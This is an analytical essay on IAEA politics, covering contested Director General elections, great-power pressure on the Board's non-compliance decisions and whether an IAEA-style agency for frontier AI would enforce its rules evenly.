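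The 1981 contest to succeed Sigvard Eklund deadlocked. Many developing countries supported Domingo Siazon of the Philippines, while Western governments favoured Hans-Hilger Haunschild of West Germany, and neither candidate could win two-thirds of the vote. Because each camp could block the other's candidate, the Board finally settled on another Swede, the former foreign minister Hans Blix, who had been neither camp's first choice.

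Blix served four terms. In 1990 the General Conference asked the Board to adopt a proper policy on appointments, and a year later the Board's Chair reported that members wanted transparent procedures with some flexibility, according to IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General*. The method Rauf describes dates from the next contest, in 1997. Egypt nominated a diplomat, Mohamed Shaker, but the Board chose another Egyptian, Mohamed ElBaradei, a lawyer who already worked for the agency and had US support.

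### The American campaign against ElBaradei

By 2004 the United States wanted ElBaradei to leave office. He had contradicted its claims about Iraq before the invasion, and he had not reported Iran's breaches as non-compliance. The official American objection to a third term was that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two.

In December 2004, The Washington Post reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching the transcripts for material to use against him. The newspaper's sources were unnamed American officials. Some of them thought he had been too helpful to Iran, but they acknowledged that the calls showed no wrongdoing. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had always assumed that governments listened in.

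Washington also needed a rival candidate. It had sounded out Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, but he declined, and nobody else came forward before nominations closed at the end of 2004. IAEA staff explained in early 2005 that if ElBaradei fell short of two-thirds, the process would start again with a new list. To block him, the United States would have needed eleven other governments to vote against an unopposed candidate, soon after its own investigators had confirmed that he was right about Iraq. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met ElBaradei, and the Board reappointed him without a vote. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

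The campaign of 2004–05 appears to have had more to do with ElBaradei than with term limits. His successor, Yukiya Amano, promised to serve only two terms but began a third in 2017, and the Board, including the United States, did not object. A two-term limit was still a respectable principle, and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN bodies, recommended one for the IAEA in 2012.

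### Amano wins by one abstention

ElBaradei did not seek a fourth term. In March 2009 the Board had to choose between Amano, Japan's ambassador in Vienna, and Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor. The United States and most Western governments supported Amano, and many developing countries supported Minty. PBS News Hour's *IAEA Members Hit Stalemate on New Leadership* (2009) described the split as one between rich and poor countries. Amano fell one vote short, according to the US Mission in Vienna, and nominations reopened.

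Both men stood again in July, joined by Luis Echávarri of Spain. US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009) gives the results of every ballot on 2 July:

| Ballot | Amano | Minty | Echávarri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination round | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Three run-offs, same result each time | 23 | 12 | out |
| Choice of leading candidate | 23 | 12 | out |
| Yes or no on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | | |

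Amano won no extra votes after the first run-off. Minty held twelve votes for four ballots, but one of his supporters abstained in the final ballot. This lowered the number of votes Amano needed from 24 to 23, and he got the job. American diplomats believed that Russia had voted for Echávarri in the opening round and then switched to Minty to block Amano.

The diplomats seem to have suspected India of abstaining. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009) reports that a week later, over lunch with them, Amano twice thanked the United States for its "crucial influence" on Argentina's abstention. He also credited Australia and France, which had brought most of the EU members on the Board to his side. The ballot was secret, and Japan never identified two of the twelve countries that voted for Minty, so nobody can be certain how individual members voted. But if Amano was right about Argentina,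 American lobbying decided the election through the separate vote that Rauf would like to abolish.

### "Solidly in the U.S. court"

The best-known evidence against Amano is US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009), a cable of 16 October 2009 that became public in late 2010. It reports a conversation he had with the American ambassador, Glyn Davies, shortly before the General Conference approved his appointment. Amano said that the developing countries were right to expect impartiality from him and that he would have to give them something. On the big strategic questions, however, he was "solidly in the U.S. court", and these included senior appointments and Iran's alleged weapons programme.

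Those words are the ambassador's, not a quotation from Amano. The ambassador had worked for Amano's election and had reason to describe the result as a success, while Amano had reason to flatter the country that had helped him. Still, other passages fit the description. Amano cited his own election when he told another American official that "if you are determined, the U.S. can do anything!" He also said he had asked Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, whether the agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria.

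The reports did change under Amano. According to Iran Times, his first one on Iran, in February 2010, left out ElBaradei's usual praise for routine cooperation and put much more emphasis on what Iran had failed to do. It also raised the possibility that Iran was still working on a nuclear warhead for a missile (Gulf News, *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*). Heinonen ran the safeguards department under both men, so the new tone probably came from Amano. But Iran had also given Amano new grounds for concern by starting to enrich uranium to nearly 20 per cent that February.

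In 2012 The Guardian reported that several former IAEA officials accused Amano of a pro-Western bias and of relying too heavily on intelligence the agency had not verified. Radio Zamaneh's *IAEA chief accused of Western bias over Iran disputes* lists Blix and Robert Kelley, an American weapons scientist who had led the IAEA's Iraq team, among those who had doubts about the agency's credibility. According to Ynet, the critics also said Amano had sidelined sceptics on his staff.

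The cable therefore shows that the United States expected Amano to be an ally and that he encouraged this expectation, but not that he changed a finding to please it. The agency's December 2015 assessment supported his claim that Iran had once done weapons research, but not the suggestion that the work was still going on in 2010. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Amano kept reporting that Iran was observing the deal's limits, which undercut the American case. He was also slow to embrace the archive that Israel had taken from Tehran. ElBaradei had faced the opposite complaint, that he was too lenient with Iran, as in The Christian Science Monitor's headline *ElBaradei leaves nuclear watchdog with legacy of honesty, Iran leniency*.

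### What the Director General controls

A Director General cannot find a state in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. But the Board usually starts from the Director General's report, and its wording can make a finding easy or awkward. ElBaradei wrote of "serious concern" about South Korea and only "concern" about Egypt, and the Board made no finding in either case.

The Syrian case shows how much can depend on who is Director General. ElBaradei never stated that the bombed building had been a reactor. Amano did so within eighteen months of taking over, and the Board voted within weeks of his statement. The inspectors had done more analysis in the meantime, but Amano could have waited longer.

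The Director General also decides whether to request a special inspection. Blix requested one in North Korea, but neither ElBaradei nor Amano did so in Syria. No government can make the request on the agency's behalf, although the Board could tell the Director General to make it.

Rauf argues that the Board may direct the Director General on policy, money and management but should not interfere with conclusions about safeguards. He cites as a warning the successful US-led campaign in 2002 to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in the middle of his term. No IAEA Director General has been dismissed mid-term, but each one who wants another term depends on the support of governments whose conduct the agency is judging.

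Senior appointments involve more open bargaining. A new Director General may replace all six deputies and about as many other key officials, according to Scoop's *IAEA*, another American cable. Large states treat some of these posts as their own. Amano told the Americans in July 2009 that Russia insisted on keeping the nuclear energy post. He urged them to keep the management post, because if they gave it up they could "never" expect to get it back. For nuclear safety and security, he wanted a "reliable person from a reliable country".

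He also told them that Rauf, who coordinated verification policy in the Director General's office, "was out", because he wanted someone closer to his thinking. The Americans wholly agreed, but Rauf kept the post until 2011. Rauf's later criticism of the agency should be read with this in mind, though it does not make his account of the voting rules less accurate.

Russia has kept its claim to the nuclear energy post despite invading Ukraine. On 16 November 2026, Grossi told the Board that he intended to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). Ukraine sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for his part in Russia's attempt to bring the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant under Russian regulation. He is to replace another Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, whom the agency suspended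 in September over a book he published under a pseudonym.

Ukraine demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and the European Union expressed regret. Grossi told the BBC that choosing a person for a job did not mean endorsing a policy or "rewarding a country". Custom explains why he chose a Russian, but not why he chose one so closely involved in the dispute over Zaporizhzhia. The post gives Ferapontov no authority over inspections, which a different department handles. But the timing was awkward, because Grossi was then running for an office that Russia could deny him.

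### Grossi overtakes Feruta

Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna when he won the post after Amano died in July 2019. His main rival was Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting Director General. World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general* lists two other candidates, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Marta Žiaková of Slovakia.

In the first formal ballot that October, Grossi received 15 votes, Feruta 14 and Zerbo 5. According to the IAEA, Feruta moved ahead by 17 to 16 with Zerbo out, and Grossi led by 20 to 14 in a later ballot, but this was still too few votes to win. Grossi then won by 24 to 10, which The National's *UN nuclear agency chooses Argentina’s Rafael Grossi as chief* described as just enough. By the 2009 counting method, 23 of the 34 votes would have been enough.

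Diplomats said at the time that the United States favoured Grossi. Eight governments changed their minds between the second ballot and the last in 2019, but no leaked cables describe the lobbying, so their reasons are much less well documented than those behind Amano's election. The Board reappointed Grossi in 2023 without a contest, and his term runs until December 2027.

### A candidate for the United Nations

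Argentina has nominated Grossi to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General on 1 January 2027. The rules for that job favor great powers much more than those for Director General. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The General Assembly then appoints the Secretary-General.

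At a press conference in Vienna in June 2026, Grossi said that a Secretary-General is neither a secular pope nor a judge and should solve problems instead of accusing people, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). This may be a good description of the office he wants, but it is hard to reconcile with his duty as Director General to tell the Board when a state has broken its obligations.

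Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica reportedly led the Security Council's first straw poll on 30 July (Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*). Grossi came second in the poll of 20 November, when nine members encouraged him and four discouraged him, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). By the tenth poll, on 30 November, his support had fallen to seven members, while eight, including three permanent members, discouraged him, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Grynspan still led with eleven votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her. By 4 December the Council had not recommended anyone.

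Grossi stayed at the IAEA during the campaign. On 27 October, speaking before the Security Council, he asked Iran for immediate access. The Council's members would decide his candidacy, and all five permanent members had taken sides on Iran. An observer could reasonably wonder whether he was choosing his words to help inspectors or to win votes.

Iran had accused Grossi of partiality before the campaign. After the first strikes in June 2025, its foreign ministry said he had written a biased report that Western governments turned into a resolution and Israel used as a pretext for war. Grossi told CBS that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report contained nothing new. His reply addresses the cause of the war better than the accusation of bias. A stronger defence against that accusation is that the uranium traces at the centre of the report came from samples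 that inspectors had begun taking under Amano. Grossi also said publicly during the bombing that the agency had no proof of a systematic weapons effort, a statement Israel and the United States would not have welcomed.

Al Jazeera's analysts doubted that China and Russia would support a candidate who was so close to Washington and whose plans for UN reform appeal to President Trump. If he did favour the United States on Iran in the hope of winning its vote, he risked losing China's and Russia's. Because the ballots were secret, it is not known which three permanent members opposed him, but his candidacy gave all five leverage over him that they do not have under the IAEA's rules.

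No contest to succeed him in Vienna had been reported by early December. If the Council chose him, the Board would have to find a new Director General a year early, with Iran's enriched uranium still unaccounted for and 12 votes still enough to block any candidate.

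## What the cases show when compared

Between 1991 and 2026, the Board decided ten main cases involving states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, counting North Korea and Iran twice each. The last three rows of the table cover states with narrower legal duties.

| Case | Legal duty | Seriousness of violation | Cooperation | Great-power stance | Board decision | Security Council action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
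| Iraq, 1991 | Comprehensive | High: secret enrichment | Obstruction, then admission | All five permanent members against Iraq | Non-compliance, referral | Had already ordered disarmament |
| Romania, 1992 | Comprehensive | Tiny | Reported itself | No objection | Reported "for information" | None |
| North Korea, 1993 | Comprehensive | Hidden plutonium, amount unknown | Refused access | US for referral, China against | Non-compliance, referral | Request to comply |
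| North Korea, 2003 | Comprehensive | High: monitoring ended | Expelled inspectors | US for, Russia abstained | Non-compliance, referral | No sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Comprehensive | High: centrifuges, weapon designs | Gave up its programme | US and UK wanted a mild report | Non-compliance, reported "for information" | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| South Korea, 2004 | Comprehensive | Small | Good, after earlier refusals | US opposed a report | No finding | None |
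| Egypt, 2005 | Comprehensive | Small but repeated | Explained itself once found out | No known pressure | No finding | None |
| Iran, 2003–06 | Comprehensive | High: 18 years of hidden work | Partial | US for; Russia and China abstained, then agreed | Non-compliance 2005, referral 2006 | Four rounds of sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Comprehensive | High: hidden reactor | Cleared the site, refused access | US for, Russia and China against | Non-compliance, referral | None |
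| Iran, 2025–26 | Comprehensive | High: unexplained uranium | Poor; none at bombed sites | US, UK and France for, Russia and China against | Non-compliance 2025, referral 2026 | One meeting |
| India, 2008 | Item-specific | None | Offered 14 reactors | US, France and Russia in favour | Approved agreement | None |
| Israel | Item-specific | None under its agreement | Keeps Dimona closed | US protects it | No finding | Non-binding request in 1981 |
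| Weapon states | Voluntary offer | None possible from weapons work | Choose what to open | Two of them drafted the NPT | No finding | Each has a veto |

### Law, conduct and power

Differences in legal duty explain why the Board made no finding about the weapon states' arsenals, India's military reactors or Dimona, since the governments responsible had not agreed to open those sites. But they don't explain why the Board treated states with the same kind of agreement differently. South Korea and Egypt had broken their agreements, yet the Board did not find either in non-compliance. In November 2003 the Board listed Iran's breaches but declined to call them non-compliance.

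The law does not explain the timing of decisions either. Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure* (2025) reports that the June 2025 resolution, adopted just before the United States and Iran were due to hold talks in Oman, did not include a referral.

A state's conduct explains more of the Board's decisions. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran hid important work and obstructed inspectors, and the Board referred all four to the Security Council. Libya had also hidden a weapons programme, but it gave the programme up and received a milder report. South Korea is the clearest exception, because its breach was somewhat worse than Romania's but the Board reported only Romania. Conduct also does not explain why the Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance for breaches it had known about since 2003.

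A state's cooperation with inspectors is an even poorer guide to the UN Security Council's response than to the Board's. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 but faced no broad UN sanctions until it had tested a nuclear bomb. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, while Iran was still admitting inspectors.

The third explanation, that powerful states get the decisions they want, is hard to test because those states often want different things, so almost any outcome will suit one of them. Two narrower versions can be checked against the cases.

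One explanation is that the United States gets its way on the Board. This fits South Korea, Syria, India and both of Iran's referrals. It does not fit November 2003, when the Europeans kept the word "non-compliance" out of the resolution on Iran against American wishes, or 2005, when the Board reappointed ElBaradei after Washington had failed to find enough support to remove him.

A permanent seat on the Security Council does not ensure that a country can protect its partners on the Board. China could not protect North Korea there in 1993, and Russia and China together could not protect Syria in 2011 or Iran in 2026. Both could do so in the Security Council, where they have vetoes. South Korea avoided a finding by the Board, but its protector had many allies there.

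The two countries that escaped a finding, South Korea and Egypt, were both American partners, but their breaches were also small. Romania's is the only other small breach in the table, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of being an American partner from the effect of committing a small breach.

### Armed action against inspected plants

Governments have also attacked or seized nuclear plants that IAEA inspectors visit. The Board can criticise such attacks even when they break no safeguards agreement, and which ones it criticises is another test of whether it treats states evenly.

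Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and seized the Chornobyl nuclear site. Ukraine was not on the Board, but Poland and Canada were, and they requested an emergency meeting two days later. The Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a Resolution* (2022) records that the Board adopted their resolution on 3 March by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam abstained, and Burundi and Mexico were absent, according to Deccan Herald's *IAEA board deplores Russian invasion of Ukraine, only two votes against* (2022).

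In *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), the IAEA Board deplored Russia's seizure of nuclear facilities and called on Russia to stop all actions at Chornobyl "and any other nuclear facility in Ukraine". It also expressed grave concern that Russian aggression was preventing inspectors from doing their work fully and safely. The text did not mention Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, which Russian forces captured the day after the Board adopted the text.

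Grossi led a mission to Zaporizhzhia and reported on it on 6 September. Nine days later the Board adopted a second resolution from Poland and Canada by 26 votes to 2, with 7 abstentions. According to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors calls upon Russia to cease all actions* (2022), the Board deplored the presence of Russian troops and staff from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, at the plant and called on Russia to cease its actions so that Ukraine could regain control. Russia's mission replied that the West had "pushed through" the resolution, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia* (2022).

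Poland's term on the Board ended that month, so Finland joined Canada in proposing the third resolution, which the Board adopted on 17 November. In it, which the IAEA (2022) published under the same title as the first, the Board told Russia to withdraw its military and other personnel from Zaporizhzhia and abandon its "baseless claims of ownership". The Board condemned the pressure on Ukrainian staff and the detention of some of them. It also rejected a Russian allegation that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material, because inspectors had found no sign of one at three sites Ukraine had asked them to check.

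The vote was 24 to 2, with 7 abstentions and two members absent, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022). India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam had abstained all three times. The other three abstentions came from Kenya, Namibia and Saudi Arabia, which NTI lists among the members elected that September. Some of the change since March therefore reflects new membership. Interfax (2022) reported that Russia's mission called the resolution unprofessional, beyond the agency's mandate and "a further step towards politicizing the work of the IAEA".

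On the same day, the Board passed a resolution on Iran by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Its members were thus almost as willing to criticise a permanent member of the Security Council as they were to criticise Iran. Despite the criticism, Russia still occupied Zaporizhzhia four years later.

By March 2026 the Board had passed seven resolutions on Ukraine. Murphy reported that the seventh, which called attacks on the power supply to Ukrainian nuclear plants a direct threat to safety, was milder than earlier ones. But the United States voted against a resolution on Ukraine for the first time, calling it "unnecessary" and unhelpful to peace. Russia, China and Niger also opposed it, and it passed by 20 votes to 4, with 10 abstentions.

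The Board was just as direct in 1981, when it condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor within days. But it did not criticise the American bombing of Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991, and it adopted no resolution condemning the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. It has therefore criticised Russia, and Israel when it acted alone, but not the United States.

These attacks differ in other ways. The Security Council had authorised the use of force against Iraq in 1991, and the Board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before Israel attacked. Zaporizhzhia is a large power station under military occupation, where an accident could spread radiation across borders. Danger alone cannot explain the Board's choices, because the Board condemned Israel's attack on Osirak even though the reactor had not started operating. The Board cited the disruption of inspections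 against Russia, but the disruption has also been severe in Iran. American involvement is the most convincing explanation for the Board's silence.

The Board's 2022 resolutions cited General Conference texts from 1985, 1990 and 2009 on attacks against nuclear facilities. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft resolution on the same subject that would have "strongly condemned" the strikes on its own sites. Howard Solomon, the acting head of the American mission, said the draft distorted international law, quoted selectively from earlier texts and would have been "overwhelmingly defeated" (Naharnet, *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*). Iran said it was deferring the draft until the next year's Conference.

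Russia and China were no more consistent. They co-sponsored Iran's draft after voting against all three 2022 resolutions on Ukraine.

### The American share of the budget

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, more than any other member. FDD's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) puts this share at roughly $200 million a year. That figure must include voluntary payments, because a quarter of the regular budget was then only a little over half that amount.

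Mandatory and voluntary contributions give a donor different kinds of leverage. Members must pay their share of the regular budget, and the Board sets each share using a scale based on the United Nations' own. This budget pays for inspections, so they don't depend on a donor's goodwill. A government can stop its voluntary contributions whenever it likes, and these pay for much of the agency's technical assistance and for extra safeguards work, such as developing new equipment.

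A country can also withhold money it owes. Under Article XIX of the Statute, it loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two years. The rule applies equally to every member, but the agency can easily absorb a small country's missing payments, whereas an American refusal to pay would quickly force the agency to cut its work.

American officials have used this leverage openly, as in the 1982 dispute over Israel's credentials. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, later reminded ElBaradei that "we pay 25 percent of your budget" while urging him to follow the American line on Iran, according to ElBaradei's memoirs, cited in Findlay's *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012). Naharnet reported that the American warning about funding in September 2025 also concerned any move to curtail Israel's rights in the agency.

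Financial pressure worked in the dispute over Israel's credentials and may have worked in 2025, but it did not make ElBaradei adopt American positions on Iran. In these examples, money was more effective in disputes among member governments than in changing what the Secretariat reported. Cutting the agency's funding would also hurt Washington, because the agency would carry out fewer of the inspections that the United States wants in Iran and elsewhere.

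### Acting alone and finding a majority

A government can withhold its contributions without anyone's permission. It can also delay sharing intelligence, as the United States did over Syria's reactor, or veto a Security Council resolution if it is a permanent member. The United States also needed no Board vote to make its 1994 agreement with North Korea.

Even the United States has to persuade other governments to win votes on the Board. Findlay describes several American efforts against ElBaradei, none of which stopped his reappointment. In one, in September 2004, the United States tried to delete the customary words "professional and impartial" from a resolution's description of the agency.

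Powerful states can still build a majority one vote at a time. Findlay writes that the West and Russia have often used inducements to "peel away" moderate members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. India's votes on Iran are the best-documented example. This kind of influence matters most in close contests, such as Amano's election in 2009.

The West can again block Board decisions that need a two-thirds majority, although Findlay also claims that the 1973 enlargement of the Board "forever ended" this ability. The NATO and EU countries on the present Board, with Japan, Australia and New Zealand, have at least 15 votes, and 12 are enough to block a budget or the appointment of a Director General. The developing countries also have enough votes to block these decisions, so neither group can pass them without outside support.

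### What scholars have found

In *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition*, Rotte, Alberty and colleagues (2026) compare Iran, South Korea, Egypt and Libya, and conclude that alliance politics "may indeed hamper" the IAEA. They treat its Board as a place where states pursue their foreign policies, and argue that when great powers compete, each has a reason to protect partners that break safeguards rules. A state under investigation can use this rivalry to avoid pressure or sanctions, or even to make a suspect programme look legitimate.

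The South Korean case supports this argument well. The Libyan case supports it less, because the Board had a good reason to be lenient with a country that was handing over its programme. In Iran's case, Russian and Chinese protection worked in the Security Council but not on the Board.

*Nuclear Authority* (2015), by the political scientist Robert L. Brown, asks why states let the IAEA exercise any power over them. Brown argues that the agency gained authority because governments found its neutral expertise useful. If he is right, powerful states have a reason to limit their interference, since other countries would stop trusting an agency that simply repeated one government's claims. The inspectors' refusal to support American claims about Iraq in 2003 shows why this independence is worth protecting, but also that a powerful state may ignore the agency's findings when they are inconvenient.

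Findlay's study, based on documents and interviews, examines the common complaint that the Board has become "politicized", which usually means that governments bring in unrelated disputes or let politics outweigh technical evidence. He warns that politicization is hard to measure because people tend to apply the word to positions they oppose. He still sees more division since the early 2000s and blames both sides. The Non-Aligned Movement formed a Vienna chapter in 2003 at Iran's instigation, and Iran used it to defend itself. John Bolton later admitted that he had wanted a quick referral of Iran partly to "finish checking the boxes" before the United States acted outside the UN.

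The main evidence for growing politicisation is that votes have become more frequent. Findlay calls the September 2005 vote on Iran the Board's first in years, but the Board had voted on North Korea in February 2003. The trend has been clearer since then. In 2011 the General Conference put off its safeguards resolution because members could not agree on the text. In 2026, according to RIA Novosti, they failed to agree on any of their five traditional resolutions. Votes are evidence that governments disagree, but they don't establish whether one government has put improper pressure on the others.

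Statistical methods can help only partly. Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons, but they did not study how powerful states influence enforcement. Ten non-compliance cases are too few to test that influence reliably, especially when the seriousness of a breach and the accused state's alliances often predict the same outcome.

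Votes on the nine Iran resolutions between 2020 and 2026 and the seven Ukraine resolutions since 2022 provide more data, with over 500 decisions by individual countries. Researchers could check whether countries that depend on American aid or protection vote with the United States more often than similar countries that do not. But a link would not prove pressure, because allies often agree for their own reasons, and both the wording and the countries voting may change from one resolution to the next.

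The seventh Ukraine resolution avoids part of this problem because the United States changed sides. If its allies had simply been following its lead, they would have changed sides too. Instead, France, Britain, Canada, Australia and Argentina all voted in favour, and the resolution passed despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China.

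## Would an AI agency on the IAEA model apply its rules evenly?

Since 2023, technology executives, scholars and heads of government have proposed an international agency to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often with the IAEA as the model. No such agency exists. If governments gave one the same kind of board, exemption for leading states and final appeal to the Security Council as the IAEA, it would probably enforce its rules unevenly too. The exemption would do more damage than in the nuclear case, because many of the dangers that worry the agency's supporters arise in the countries that would be exempt.

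### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the American company OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies used their models. They did not say which governments would run it.

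UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the next month that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. His advisers were more cautious. In September 2024 they recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and left an agency with verification powers to be considered later if the risks grew.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor whether countries properly regulate their own developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The agency could grow out of a network of AI safety institutes set up by the United States and its allies. A companion treaty would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips.

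*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also relies on withholding chips from outsiders, but promises participants a share of AI's benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive a bolder proposal, made by American officials in 1946, for an international body to own and run all dangerous nuclear activities.

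In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately suggested a global "technology stability" body, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

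A more detailed text followed on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised common methods for evaluating models, publication of non-sensitive findings, and better reporting of serious incidents. The developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control. But the declaration creates no agency, and the companies accept outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements.

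| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would check | Who would decide on violations | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Not specified | Projects above a threshold | The agency | The agency, by restricting use |
| Belfield, 2024 | Would grow out of allied safety institutes | National regulation of AI companies | The agency, through certification | States that export chips |
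| Leaders' call, 2026 | Not specified | Standards for frontier AI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | No new body | Companies' models and safety practices | National authorities | National authorities |

The more governments have been involved, the less power they have offered to an international inspector. Altman is also asking for less than he once did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists common standards and incident reporting among the proposals he made to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, but no inspectorate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further at the same meeting and asked for a system that would let states assess the most capable models and verify one another's commitments.

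### What the United States, China and the UN want now

The United States rejects international oversight of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, dismissed a global framework for governing AI and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships between free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). That month he brought together technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

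China is more welcoming, at least in principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But China did not sign the leaders' call, and has put its effort into an organisation of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organisation's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no inspection powers. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

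Guterres now asks for a "multilateral framework" rather than an agency. In Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to agree on one within a year and back it with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

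UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, long before his deadline. Grossi, who hopes to succeed him, told RIA Novosti in July that he was against global control of AI.

### Who would hold the lasting seats

The IAEA's formula gives ten seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the agency's eight geographic areas has no state among those ten, the most advanced state in that area also gets a seat. An AI board would need its own measure of advancement. Computing power is the obvious candidate because training the best models takes vast amounts of it and chips are easier to count than talent.

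*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset and China 15 per cent. The figures date from early 2025 and miss many private data centres. They are good enough to identify the two leaders but not to rank the other countries, so most of the names below are guesses.

| Seat | Likely holders |
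|---|---|
| Ten most advanced overall | United States and China; then perhaps Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom |
| Latin America | Brazil |
| Eastern Europe | Russia or Poland |
| Africa | South Africa |
| Southeast Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Malaysia or Singapore |

If these guesses are right, 14 states would hold lasting seats, one more than on the IAEA Board. At least nine of the eleven countries that the Board designates every year would also have seats on the AI agency's board. South Korea would gain a lasting seat, and Russia's seat would depend on its region.

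The choice of measure would be as contentious as it was in 1956. American companies are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and the agency could credit this capacity to the Emirates by location or to the United States by ownership. The Netherlands could repeat Belgium's old argument about uranium, because only a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips but is not a UN member, and China would surely keep it off the board. The IAEA faced the same problem in 1971, when it accepted the government in Beijing as China's representative and Taiwan lost its membership, though inspectors still visit Taiwan's reactors.

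With the IAEA's 22 elected seats added, this board would have 36 members, and a resolution would need 19 votes if everyone voted. The United States and China, which have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 2025 dataset, would have one vote each. The formula would give about a dozen middle-ranking countries lasting influence over the agency, but neither the United States nor China would control it. That gives both a reason to stay out, or to join only if the agency could not inspect them.

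### Why an exemption would defeat the purpose

The weapon states' exemption is unfair but compatible with the NPT's main aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have a different task. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned the Security Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of human control over AI systems. Frontier AI companies are the most likely to build a system that nobody can control, and their success also concentrates power.

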